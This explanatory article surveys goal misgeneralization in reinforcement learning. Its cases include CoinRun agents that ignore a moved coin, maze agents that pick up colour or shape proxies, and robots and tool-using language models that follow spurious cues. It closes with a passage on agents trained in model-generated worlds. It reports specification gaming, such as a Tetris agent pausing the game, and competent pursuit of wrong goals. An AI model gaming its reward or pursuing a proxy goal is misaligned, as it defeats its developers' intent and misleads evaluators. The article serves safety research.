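# Hidden spurious correlations in generated training worlds and how they can give agents the wrong goal

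## How a generated training world can teach the wrong goal

A hidden spurious correlation is a regular link, which nobody planned or noticed, between what an AI agent should pursue and some irrelevant detail of its training worlds. An agent can learn to pursue the detail, earn full or nearly full reward throughout training, and go to the wrong place as soon as the link breaks. Researchers first demonstrated this kind of failure in 2022, in small video games whose rules people had written. It has become more pressing since, because developers have begun to train agents in worlds that another AI model generates, potentially more of them than anyone could look through.

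### Agents, rewards and levels

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action. It then receives a new observation and a reward, which is a number that measures progress on its task. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward per attempt, averaged over all the worlds in which the agent practises. A world that comes up once in a thousand attempts therefore has only a thousandth of the weight in that average.

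A level is one such world, with its walls and objects in fixed places. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats a level as one setting of an environment's free parameters. The setting determines where the agent can start and how the world responds to the agent's actions, possibly with some randomness.

The oldest way to make a level is to build it by hand. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue for producing environments automatically and at scale, but they grant that expert design is often the fastest route to a good test suite. Building by hand doesn't produce enough levels for training, though, because agents overfit to small collections. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number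 of training levels in sixteen simple games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Drawing that many by hand is impractical, so these games use short programs with hand-written rules that turn random numbers into layouts, and every attempt can take place in a new maze with the cheese in a new place.

A level can also come from a model. A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next, given what the agent has seen and what it does. It can stand in for the whole world by producing the next scene each time the agent acts. A language model can also write the level as code or text. Both methods produce a generated world, one that no person built. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents purely inside a world model that had learned from a fairly narrow set of recordings,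 and the agents still performed strongly in game environments they had never seen. On a much larger scale, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* turns a text prompt or an image into about a minute of interactive world, and the company lists training agents among its future uses. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk on an earlier version, describes the prospect as an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments.

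### A key beside a red door

Suppose a designer wants to train an agent to fetch keys. She prompts a generator for "a key in a house", trains the agent in 1,000 of the resulting houses, and gives it a reward of 1 for reaching the key and 0 otherwise. The reward correctly matches the intended goal of reaching the key. But in 999 of the houses, the key lies beside a red door. The red door is an incidental feature, because the designer didn't ask for it and it has no bearing on whether the agent has reached the key. The link between door and key is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in these houses but need not hold in any others.

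An agent that looks for the key earns 1,000 points over the whole training set. An agent that looks for the red door, and reaches the key only because it happens to be there, earns 999. "Go to the red door" is a proxy goal, which earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior in other levels. The two agents' rewards differ only in the house where the key lies on a kitchen table, and that one-point difference is the only evidence in the training set against going to the red door. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level of this kind distinguishing, because pursuing the proxy goal there earns less than pursuing the intended one.

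Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this arithmetic as a theorem. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. No real training run is perfect, so let ε be the largest shortfall from the best possible average reward that still counts as success. A policy that pursues the proxy goal flawlessly loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average falls short by at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can therefore succeed and still produce the proxy-seeking policy. In the red-door houses, α is 0.001. If both agents move to homes where the key lies by a red door only one time in ten, the door-seeker's average reward drops from 0.999 to 0.1, while the key-seeker still earns 1.

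The theorem shows that this can happen, but which policy a network will learn depends on what is easy for it to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect learned proxies to be easier than the intended goal, either because they involve simpler features or because they provide feedback more often. A red door, for example, is larger than a key and visible from down the hall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues also name two conditions they consider necessary but not sufficient. The training levels must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new places, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. A generator that varies the rooms, furniture and light between houses but keeps the key by the red door would satisfy both. The variety teaches the agent to get around houses but doesn't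 weaken the link between the key and the door.

An ordinary test wouldn't give the designer much warning. If she tests the door-seeker on 100 new houses from the same generator, there is about a 90 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 100) that every house has its key beside a red door, in which case the agent gets a perfect score. Otherwise it probably scores 99, which looks like noise. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this risk that agents perform well in training and evaluation, then behave unexpectedly after deployment.

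### Wrong rewards, clumsy agents and wrong goals

The door-seeker is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward stays competent in new levels but pursues a proxy goal.

That last condition separates it from a badly written reward. If the designer had rewarded the agent for standing next to a red door, assuming that the key would always be there, the agent would have learned exactly what she rewarded. Researchers call this reward misspecification, and when a system exploits the flaw they call it specification gaming or reward hacking. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris and learned to pause the game so that it never lost. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws the same distinction, between an objective that doesn't match the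 developer's intention and an objective that the system follows in training but applies in unintended ways elsewhere. A designer can repair a bad reward by writing a better one, but in the red-door houses the reward has no flaw to repair.

Learning the wrong goal is different from plain incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind experiment in which an agent showed both. The agent's task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It earned points for each correct sphere and lost points for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it became incompetent, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot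 that always took a wrong order, the agent steered through the obstacles as skilfully as before and followed the bot from one penalty to the next, although its own observations included the reward it was losing.

An agent that does nothing or moves at random in this game usually scores 0 or 1, while the skilful follower scored well below zero. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent risks only accidents, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Competent failure is also more worrying because people are slower to notice it. They would spot a robot stuck in a corner on the first day, but might assume that one moving purposefully through the house was working.

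The word "goal" has a weak meaning here. Shah and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour be consistent with doing some task well, and they state that the agent need not represent a goal internally or desire anything. Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical definition. They compare the explanation that the agent acts to maximize some reward with the explanation that it merely executes a fixed policy that nobody optimized for anything. If the first explanation makes the agent's observed path more probable and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralized under this definition.

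Estimates of how much harm this could cause outside games are extrapolations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists goal misgeneralization as one way people could lose control of powerful agents, even when the goal is perfectly specified. Shah and colleagues reach similar conclusions from hypothetical cases, but their demonstrations were on the scale of the coloured spheres.

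### The same flaw in image classifiers

Machine learning researchers knew about this problem before anyone studied it in agents. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to detect grass, and fail on a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues call this shortcut learning. They describe a classifier that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital each scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

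Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy example that closely matches the red-door houses. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with stars always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance once the positions varied freely, because it had learned the corners and ignored the shapes. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network had no way to tell from them which one the researchers intended. More data of the same sort usually doesn't help, because shortcut opportunities rarely disappear as datasets grow, according to Geirhos and colleagues. A million houses from the red-door generator would contain about a thousand exceptions, which is still one in a thousand.

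Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that agents are different because a shortcut can replace the reward function itself, not just a way of acting. "Walk twenty steps and turn left" is a shortcut policy, and it fails when the hallway changes. But an agent that has learned the goal "get to the red door" can still pursue it on any floor plan, because its skill in finding routes is intact.

### What makes a correlation hidden

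Every way of producing levels leaves regularities in them, many of which are harmless or deliberate. People can read some of these regularities but not others. CoinRun, one of the sixteen games by Cobbe and colleagues, places a coin at the far right of the level, as they state in their short description of the game. In Leaper, another of the games, the player crosses a road and then a river, and they note that the numbers of road lanes and water lanes are positively correlated. A designer who wonders what an agent might pick up on can read these rules, find the line of code that fixes the coin's position, and change it. This edit let researchers show that agents trained on CoinRun run to the end of the level and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. On the companion website to their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues describe making this edit.

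Zhang and colleagues explain how worlds made by a generative model differ from those made by a rule-based generator. A rule-based generator uses explicit code to turn random numbers into an environment, so a person can reproduce any level exactly, run tests on it, and change one property while keeping the rest fixed. A generative model samples an environment from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt. Where it places the key depends on millions or billions of network weights, which reflect the videos, games and text it was trained on, rather than on any line of code. Zhang and colleagues favour a hybrid in which code fixes the rules and a language model fills in the contents, such as web pages, characters and stories. A designer could still read the rules, but the contents might contain correlations of their own.

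A prompt specifies only what its author thought to mention. One of Google DeepMind's sample prompts for Genie 4 turns an illustration of a city street into a world to explore. It asks for a mix of vehicles and adds, "Not all cars should be taxis." Presumably someone had seen a street full of taxis or worried about getting one. A developer who generates a million streets without looking at any of them wouldn't know to add that sentence.

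The correlation can be easy to see. A person who walked through twenty of the red-door houses would probably spot it. A program could also count how often a red door stands within two metres of the key, but only if someone already suspected the doors. Without that suspicion, the candidates include the wallpaper, the light, the side of the house, the distance from the entrance, and every combination of these. Human viewers can also miss cues that a model uses. Geirhos and colleagues point out that image classifiers can exploit fine patterns almost invisible to people. They also repeat a story from the researcher Nicholas Rawlins about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats see colour poorly, but were actually smelling the paint.

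Current advice on quality control isn't aimed at this problem. Zhang and colleagues propose that makers of large environment suites report whether the environments run, whether the reward is reliable, how wide a range of rules they cover, how complex they are and what they cost. The red-door houses could do well on nearly all of these measures. Zhang and colleagues also propose controlled changes to one component at a time, which would expose the link if someone chose to vary the colour of the doors.

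All the cases that follow raise the question of whether anyone can find or break such links without a person viewing the worlds. Training that varied door colours along with everything else would break the link even if nobody knew about it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues test a remedy that favours training levels with high regret (the best reward achievable in a level minus the reward the agent gets). This also requires no prior knowledge of the proxy goal, but training must be able to reach levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, and the reward must be reliable in those levels. A maze game with written rules can meet both conditions. If a generator puts keys only beside red doors, the method has no such level to select.

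## CoinRun: agents that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game in the style of Sonic. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past stationary hazards and moving monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. The attempt ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps, and only the coin brings any reward. The number of levels is practically endless, and their difficulty varies widely.

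The designers, however, put the coin at the end of every level, so an agent that always runs right can earn as much as one that goes after coins. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested which of these behaviors an agent learns. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is a fuller version of this work, with additional experiments.

The agents were small neural networks that saw only the current screen and had no memory of earlier ones. Each trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. It received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. By the end of training, the agents reliably got through the levels to the coin.

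The researchers then moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could reach, and changed nothing else. The agents got past the obstacles as competently as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour in ten training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment to test a remedy. In their paper, *CoinRun*, they describe an agent that reaches the right-hand wall and jumps up and down against it, with the coin in plain view behind it. In training, the attempt had always ended there, because that was where the coin was.

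### How often the agents missed the coin

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so a raw success rate is weak evidence of what it is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out a baseline for how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. They counted a run as goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin but still reached the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin always at the end failed this way less often than the baseline, so they may have responded slightly to the coin.

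Langosco and colleagues show these rates only in a chart, but Armstrong and colleagues give exact figures. Over 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, their trained agent collected the coin 59.13 percent of the time. A crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it 55.50 percent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues think the gap of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since an agent that dies less often passes more coins. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

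Shah and colleagues checked this more directly. They trained their own agent with the coin at the end, tested it with coins elsewhere, and then made the coins invisible. Its average reward over 1,000 episodes hardly changed. Nearly all of the agent's successes were accidents, though someone who saw only the 59 percent might conclude that it had half learned to collect coins.

### A small share of random coins

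Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with a randomly placed coin in some of the levels. The 2021 version of the study used shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11 percent, and the 2022 version extended the range to 20 percent. With random coins in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents went to the end and missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. One reader of the forum post announcing the results, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), interpreted the chart as showing that 2 percent had cut the failure to about a third.

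The same reader noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. He guessed that a few random coins might be enough to teach an agent that running right isn't the whole task, but not enough to teach it the harder task well.

An agent that ignores the coin loses surprisingly little reward. Armstrong and colleagues' agent missed 41 percent of randomly placed coins. If 2 percent of levels have such coins, an agent with that miss rate loses 41 percent of 2 percent, or about 0.8 percent of the total reward. The theorem about the red-door houses shows that when so little reward is lost, a training run can count as successful and still produce the proxy-seeking agent. In CoinRun, the agent still mostly learned to go for the coin. But the exceptions in the red-door houses were twenty times rarer, at one in a thousand, and there is no CoinRun result for a share that low. Abdel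 Sadek and colleagues later tested much rarer exceptions in a maze game.

Shah and colleagues also tried placing every coin at random within a stretch at the right-hand end of the level, rather than scattering a few coins over the whole level, and they varied the length of that stretch. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. The program moved coins in steps of 10 percent of the level's length, so this agent had apparently seen coins at only three distances from the start.

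In one experiment, exceptions were rare but could appear anywhere, while in the other they were common but stayed close to the coin's usual place. Shah and colleagues also used a different training algorithm and network, so neither the failure nor its fix depended on one group's code.

### Cheese, gems and keys

One of three companion experiments by Langosco and colleagues gives reason not to treat 2 percent as a general rule. The agent was a mouse that had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Each training maze was new, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers placed the cheese randomly, the mouse ignored it and found its way to the corner.

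They then tried to break the link by placing the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training, and enlarging the region from one run to the next. Larger regions helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues call somewhat surprising. In CoinRun, a similar change by Shah and colleagues worked almost at once. The exceptions stayed near the usual spot in both games, so their closeness can't explain the difference. The amount of variety needed seems to depend on the game, the agent or both, and these experiments don't provide a way to calculate it in advance.

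In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. In testing, it had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the colour of its training goal, and a red diagonal line, which matched the shape. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal, but nothing in its training distinguished seeking lines from seeking yellow objects. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization*, a follow-up with more than 1,000 agents, found that changing only the random seed can change an agent's preference between colour and shape.

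The keys-and-chests game is different, because the proxy there is a useful step towards the reward. The agent picks up keys, uses one key to open each chest, and gets a reward for each chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In a level with three keys and six chests, for example, every key can open a chest, so an agent that grabs every key it sees does well. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

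The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. Koch and colleagues report that it sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory, shown in the top right corner of the screen. They describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent was misled because the designers had made one object scarcer than another, not because of a landmark or colour. A generator could easily create the same imbalance without anyone asking for it.

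### Running right, or running to the wall

An agent that ignores the coin could have learned either to move right or to head for the tall wall at the end of the level. Both goals produce the same behaviour in an ordinary CoinRun level. Langosco and colleagues ran a series of experiments to tell them apart, and the results favoured moving right.

The agent's network had two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor chose the next action. The critic estimated how much reward was still to come, and training used that estimate to determine whether an action had turned out better or worse than expected. The critic didn't choose actions, so its estimates didn't have to match the actor's choices.

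In CoinRun, the actor and critic didn't agree, although they were parts of one network trained on the same correct reward. In a test level that jbkjr and Langosco followed throughout, the critic's estimate may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. The researchers also calculated which pixels most influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out, while the coin, enemies and saws mattered only occasionally. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned a proxy based on location, the end of the level, while the actor had learned one based on direction.

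This matters for finding a wrong goal by examining the agent instead of its worlds. Using the critic to infer what the agent values would have suggested an agent that heads for the wall. Pixel maps are also hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues found the signs of the effects confusing, since saws sometimes appeared to be good, so they looked only at the size of each effect. They caution that the maps can show only that the wall seemed more important to the critic than the coin, not that the coin was unimportant.

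*Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier interpretability study, examined a CoinRun agent in ordinary levels and found what looked like a coin detector, along with signs that the agent valued the coin. jbkjr and Langosco put the same published agent into levels with randomly placed coins, and it ran past them to the end. When they repeated the analysis on those levels, they no longer found a feature that picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. The earlier analysis had used levels where the coin was always at the end, so it could not separate the two.

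### What the experimenters already knew

The most important difference from a generated world is that these researchers knew which correlations to test. They had built the link between cheese and corner themselves, and they chose the ratio of keys to chests. They inherited CoinRun's link between the coin and the end of the level, but it was already known, and they could move the coin, keep the reward correct and watch what the agent did.

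CoinRun partly resembles the hidden case. The game's designers wanted to test whether agents could cope with new levels, and presumably didn't intend the coin's position as a trap. Other researchers trained agents on the game and studied one of them closely without reporting that it would run past a coin. The convention of placing the coin at the end of the level looked harmless but gave agents the wrong goal, and this was discovered when someone thought to break the convention. The experiment doesn't show how anyone would find such a convention among the thousands that a generative model might follow.

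The fix doesn't carry over directly to other environments. CoinRun's levels already varied a great deal, but Langosco and colleagues point out that this variety didn't prevent the failure, because the coin was still always at the end of the level. They had to vary the coin's position specifically. Shah and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty with more diverse training, because designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment, and they often fail to do so even for image classifiers.

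The 2 percent result is still encouraging for one kind of generator. If a model puts the key away from the red door in one house out of fifty, it supplies the exceptions itself, and nobody needs to notice that keys are usually by red doors. But the randomly placed coins in the experiment came from the same distribution as the test, while a generator's exceptions could have their own pattern. If every key that isn't by a red door is on a kitchen table, an agent could learn to check both places and never learn to look for keys. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested patterned exceptions.

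The experiments also can't show how common the problem is. Koch and colleagues say they showed that such failures exist, not that they will occur in problems people care about, though they think there are good arguments that they will. CoinRun is close to a worst case because the coin was at the end of every training level, and an agent could pursue the proxy by doing little more than holding down one button. A generated world might contain hundreds of weaker correlations, and an agent might ignore them all.

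Shah and colleagues admit the same about many of their own examples, which they designed to produce the failure. They suggest a better measurement, in which researchers vary at test the features that stayed fixed in training and count what fraction lead the agent to a wrong goal. More recent work is more systematic. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and treats an agent's eventual goal as something to predict from how it was trained.

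## Maze agents trained on coloured shapes: which feature becomes the goal

In a maze where the only object is a red cross, an agent can earn full reward by going to red things, to crosses, or to anything that isn't a wall. All three goals earn the same reward, so something else must determine which one the agent learns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar question in classifiers and separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A network may rely on a less predictive feature because that feature is more available.

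Brown and Young studied which feature becomes the goal when agents learn to reach coloured shapes in mazes (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Twelve objects and 298 agents

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every square has a one-in-five chance of being a wall. The agent sees a picture of the whole maze and moves one square at a time. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. An attempt lasts at most 200 steps. There are twelve goal objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

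Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, with a new maze for every attempt. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of eight red or black objects. This made 108 agents in all, 96 of them trained in two stages. For a later analysis they added 190 more, whose training included mazes with a second object that gave no reward.

Each test maze held two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither. They added the colour green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent attempted every pair 100 times.

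### Whether the choices form a ranking

An agent might choose inconsistently in these tests, preferring red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to red crosses. No single goal would then explain its choices. To check for this, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which rates chess players from their wins and losses. Each object gets one score per agent, and the gap between two objects' scores predicts the odds that the agent reaches one rather than the other. If one object is 400 points ahead, the agent should reach it ten times for every time it reaches the other. "Neither object" is also scored as an outcome, at zero, so a negative score means that the agent more often reaches nothing than reaches that object.

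Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairings and used them to predict the rest. When near-ties were excluded, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs. The choices mostly fit a single ranking, though nothing in training required that.

This is evidence of goals only in the weak sense that Shah and colleagues use. A detector that responds more strongly to some pictures than to others would also produce a consistent ranking. Most objects had negative scores, meaning the agents weren't drawn to them. Agents trained on more colours and shapes pursued more objects.

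### Salience, persistence and blocking

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature to see how each feature affected the rankings. Shape usually outweighed colour. Crosses attracted agents most strongly, and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. The agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, but the agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things and only weakly for diamonds. Both training objects were red, and colour and shape were perfectly correlated in both training sets. If a designer had wanted these agents to seek shapes, only the one trained on the cross would have learned the intended goal.

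Other maze agents have favoured colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it later chose a yellow gem over a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced much of this preference to the way computers store colour. A digital image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. In their simplified version of the maze, most agents also chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. These agents had most likely learned to find the yellow line through the green channel, so their choice of the green line only looks like a preference for shape.

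Ramanauskas and Şimşek also noticed that the original game shrinks each picture before the agent sees it. This made the line invisible about half of the time and the gem invisible only about a fifth of the time, though both objects are clear in the full-size levels. So salience depends on the network and on how the game draws its objects, and a person can misjudge it by looking at the levels.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither earned a reward in the second stage. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents.

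When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also interfered with what the agent learned in the second. An agent that trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start did. It already earned the reward by going to red objects, so it had little reason to learn about crosses. With some pairs of goals, the training reward didn't dip when the goal changed.

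Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". *PALMS* (2026), which presents software for simulating theories of conditioning, describes it as impaired learning about a new cue when other cues present already predict the outcome. Blocking makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

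### Predicting a goal from its training history

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights of the agent's network with ten numbers called latent variables and simulates training on those.

In the calculation, each object is represented by a list, φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for every other feature. A table, S, sets how strongly each latent variable affects the value of each feature. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, where w is the list of latent variables. When an object is alone in a maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v).

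Simulated training changes w to increase J = p + τh(p). Here h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which measures how undecided the agent is, and τ sets how much the entropy counts. Entropy is highest when p is one half, so this term keeps the agent from becoming certain and stops the goal's value v from growing past 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so growth stops when the agent reaches its goal about 81 percent of the time. The program takes 100 steps in the direction that increases J. If there is a second stage, it repeats the process with the new goal, starting from the latent variables that the first stage produced.

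A simplified example shows how this produces blocking. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at 0, and training stops when the values of the goal's features add up to 4. Training on a red diamond gives red a value of 2 and diamonds a value of 2. If the next goal is a red cross, red already contributes 2, so training splits the remaining 2 equally between red and crosses. Red ends at 3, crosses at 1, and diamonds stay at 2. The agent now values a red diamond at 5 and a red cross at 4, even though it was just trained on the red cross. If the order is reversed, crosses end at 2 and diamonds at 1.

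In the fitted model, some features gain value faster than others. Training on a red cross raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red, while training on a red diamond raises the value of red about a quarter more than the value of diamonds. Both results match what those two agents did. Training on one feature can also raise the value of another. For example, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, although no agent had met a circle in training.

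To predict a choice between objects a and b, the model gives each object a weight of e^v and gives reaching neither a weight of 1. The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. An outer loop then adjusts S, τ and the starting value of the latent variables, 57 numbers in all, to match the observed choices of all 298 agents as closely as possible.

The fitted model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 percent of the pairs that weren't near-ties. Its accuracy fell to 79.03 percent when Brown and Young excluded attempts that reached neither object, presumably because this brought in more pairs in which the agent rarely went for either one. The model did almost as well on training histories held out of the fitting. A model fitted only to single-stage agents predicted two-stage agents' preferences much better than chance, though less well than the full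 model.

The model predicts preferences better when it includes an agent's history. A simpler version that considers only the last stage got 77.28 percent of the preferences right. Another that includes both goals but ignores their order got 87.10 percent, almost as many as the full model. Order can greatly affect a particular agent, but it explains little of the overall variation, and Brown and Young suspect that their model doesn't fully capture its effects. The model also adds the values of colour and shape, which may not work for a goal such as finding the key that fits a particular lock.

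A bigger obstacle to using this model on generated worlds is that it needs a list of features, and a feature nobody has noticed won't be on the list. Brown and Young also had to train and test many agents to measure how salient each feature was.

### Equal correlations in larger models

The maze results suggest that counting how often a key and a red door appear together wouldn't show how dangerous the link is. If every key lies beside a red door and also on the left side of the house, an agent might learn one of these cues and ignore the other. The order in which a generator supplies houses could matter too, because an agent that learned to seek red doors in an early batch might learn little about keys from a later batch where they still lie beside red doors.

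These are extrapolations from tiny mazes and small convolutional networks, the kind commonly used for images. Each agent was also trained with only one random seed, though Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this. The similar histories help with averages more than with single cases such as the red-diamond agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents that differed only in their seed, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

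Pretrained robot policies, which learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from a reward, also favour some cues over others. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a policy called π0 on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle. When they gave it the second task's instruction with the first task's camera angle, it carried out the first task. They suggest that networks favour whatever differs most between sets of training data. In large robot datasets, the images differ more than the wording of the instructions.

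The training data only partly explains which feature becomes the goal. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several policies on the same two simulated tasks and then swapped the camera angles. π0 followed the angle instead of the instruction in 99 percent of trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, never did, but it completed the instructed task in only 10 percent of trials, so it avoided the proxy goal but didn't reliably learn the intended one.

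Gerigk and colleagues also taught a real robot to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left. When they swapped the colours, a variant of SmolVLA followed the colour in 17.5 percent of trials. They then trained it with a blue towel in the background of every purple-cup demonstration, and it followed the visual cues in every mismatched trial. Cup colour predicted the task perfectly in both training sets. The difference is large, but each result comes from a single trained policy.

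Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used reinforcement learning to train language models that could search the web or run Python code. The models practised on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In each training run, the researchers attached one irrelevant cue to every factual question, so all three cues they tested matched the factual questions perfectly. They then put the cues on easy maths problems, where searching is no help. A tag that looked like a web index entry raised the share of searches by 39.2 percentage points, a tag reading "reference" by 20.1 points, and an instruction about the format of the answer by 9.5 points. On harder maths problems, the format instruction had the largest effect, so the ranking of the cues wasn't stable.

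In training, the maths problems came with cues that suggested programming, but these had little effect on the agents' use of Python. The agents had become much better at factual questions but hardly any better at maths. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. They tested only two tools, but if this holds more widely, a correlation that is harmless for a weak agent could mislead a more capable one.

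### Earlier training in larger models

Earlier training can also determine what a larger model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model on the same statements of preference about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

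How long an early preference lasts depends on the later training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), language models first learned to answer survey questions by imitating various mixtures of Democratic and Republican majority opinions. A second round of imitation on a balanced mixture removed the resulting lean. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with the same balanced mixture left most of the lean in place. For some models, no mixture restored balance when the training sequence included reinforcement learning.

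Ordinary tests between stages may miss these differences. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared language models that performed alike on tests of refusal, capability and instruction following. The models still diverged when given identical further training, because the last data they had seen before learning to follow instructions was different.

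## SIMA 2 and Genie: an agent practising in worlds made by a model

People wrote the rules that generated every level in the CoinRun and maze experiments. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that acts in three-dimensional worlds, has also practised in levels that a neural network produced from a prompt. Another AI model scored its attempts, and the agent then trained on the results. No one has shown that SIMA 2 learned a wrong goal this way, but its training has most of the features assumed in the red-door houses example.

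### From a prompt to a world

The worlds came from Genie 3, a world model that Google DeepMind introduced in August 2025. A user gives it a text description or a starting image, then moves around with a keyboard and mouse. The model generates each new picture in response, at 24 pictures a second according to the NeurIPS abstract. The user can also type a change while the world is running, such as adding a waterfall to a cliff.

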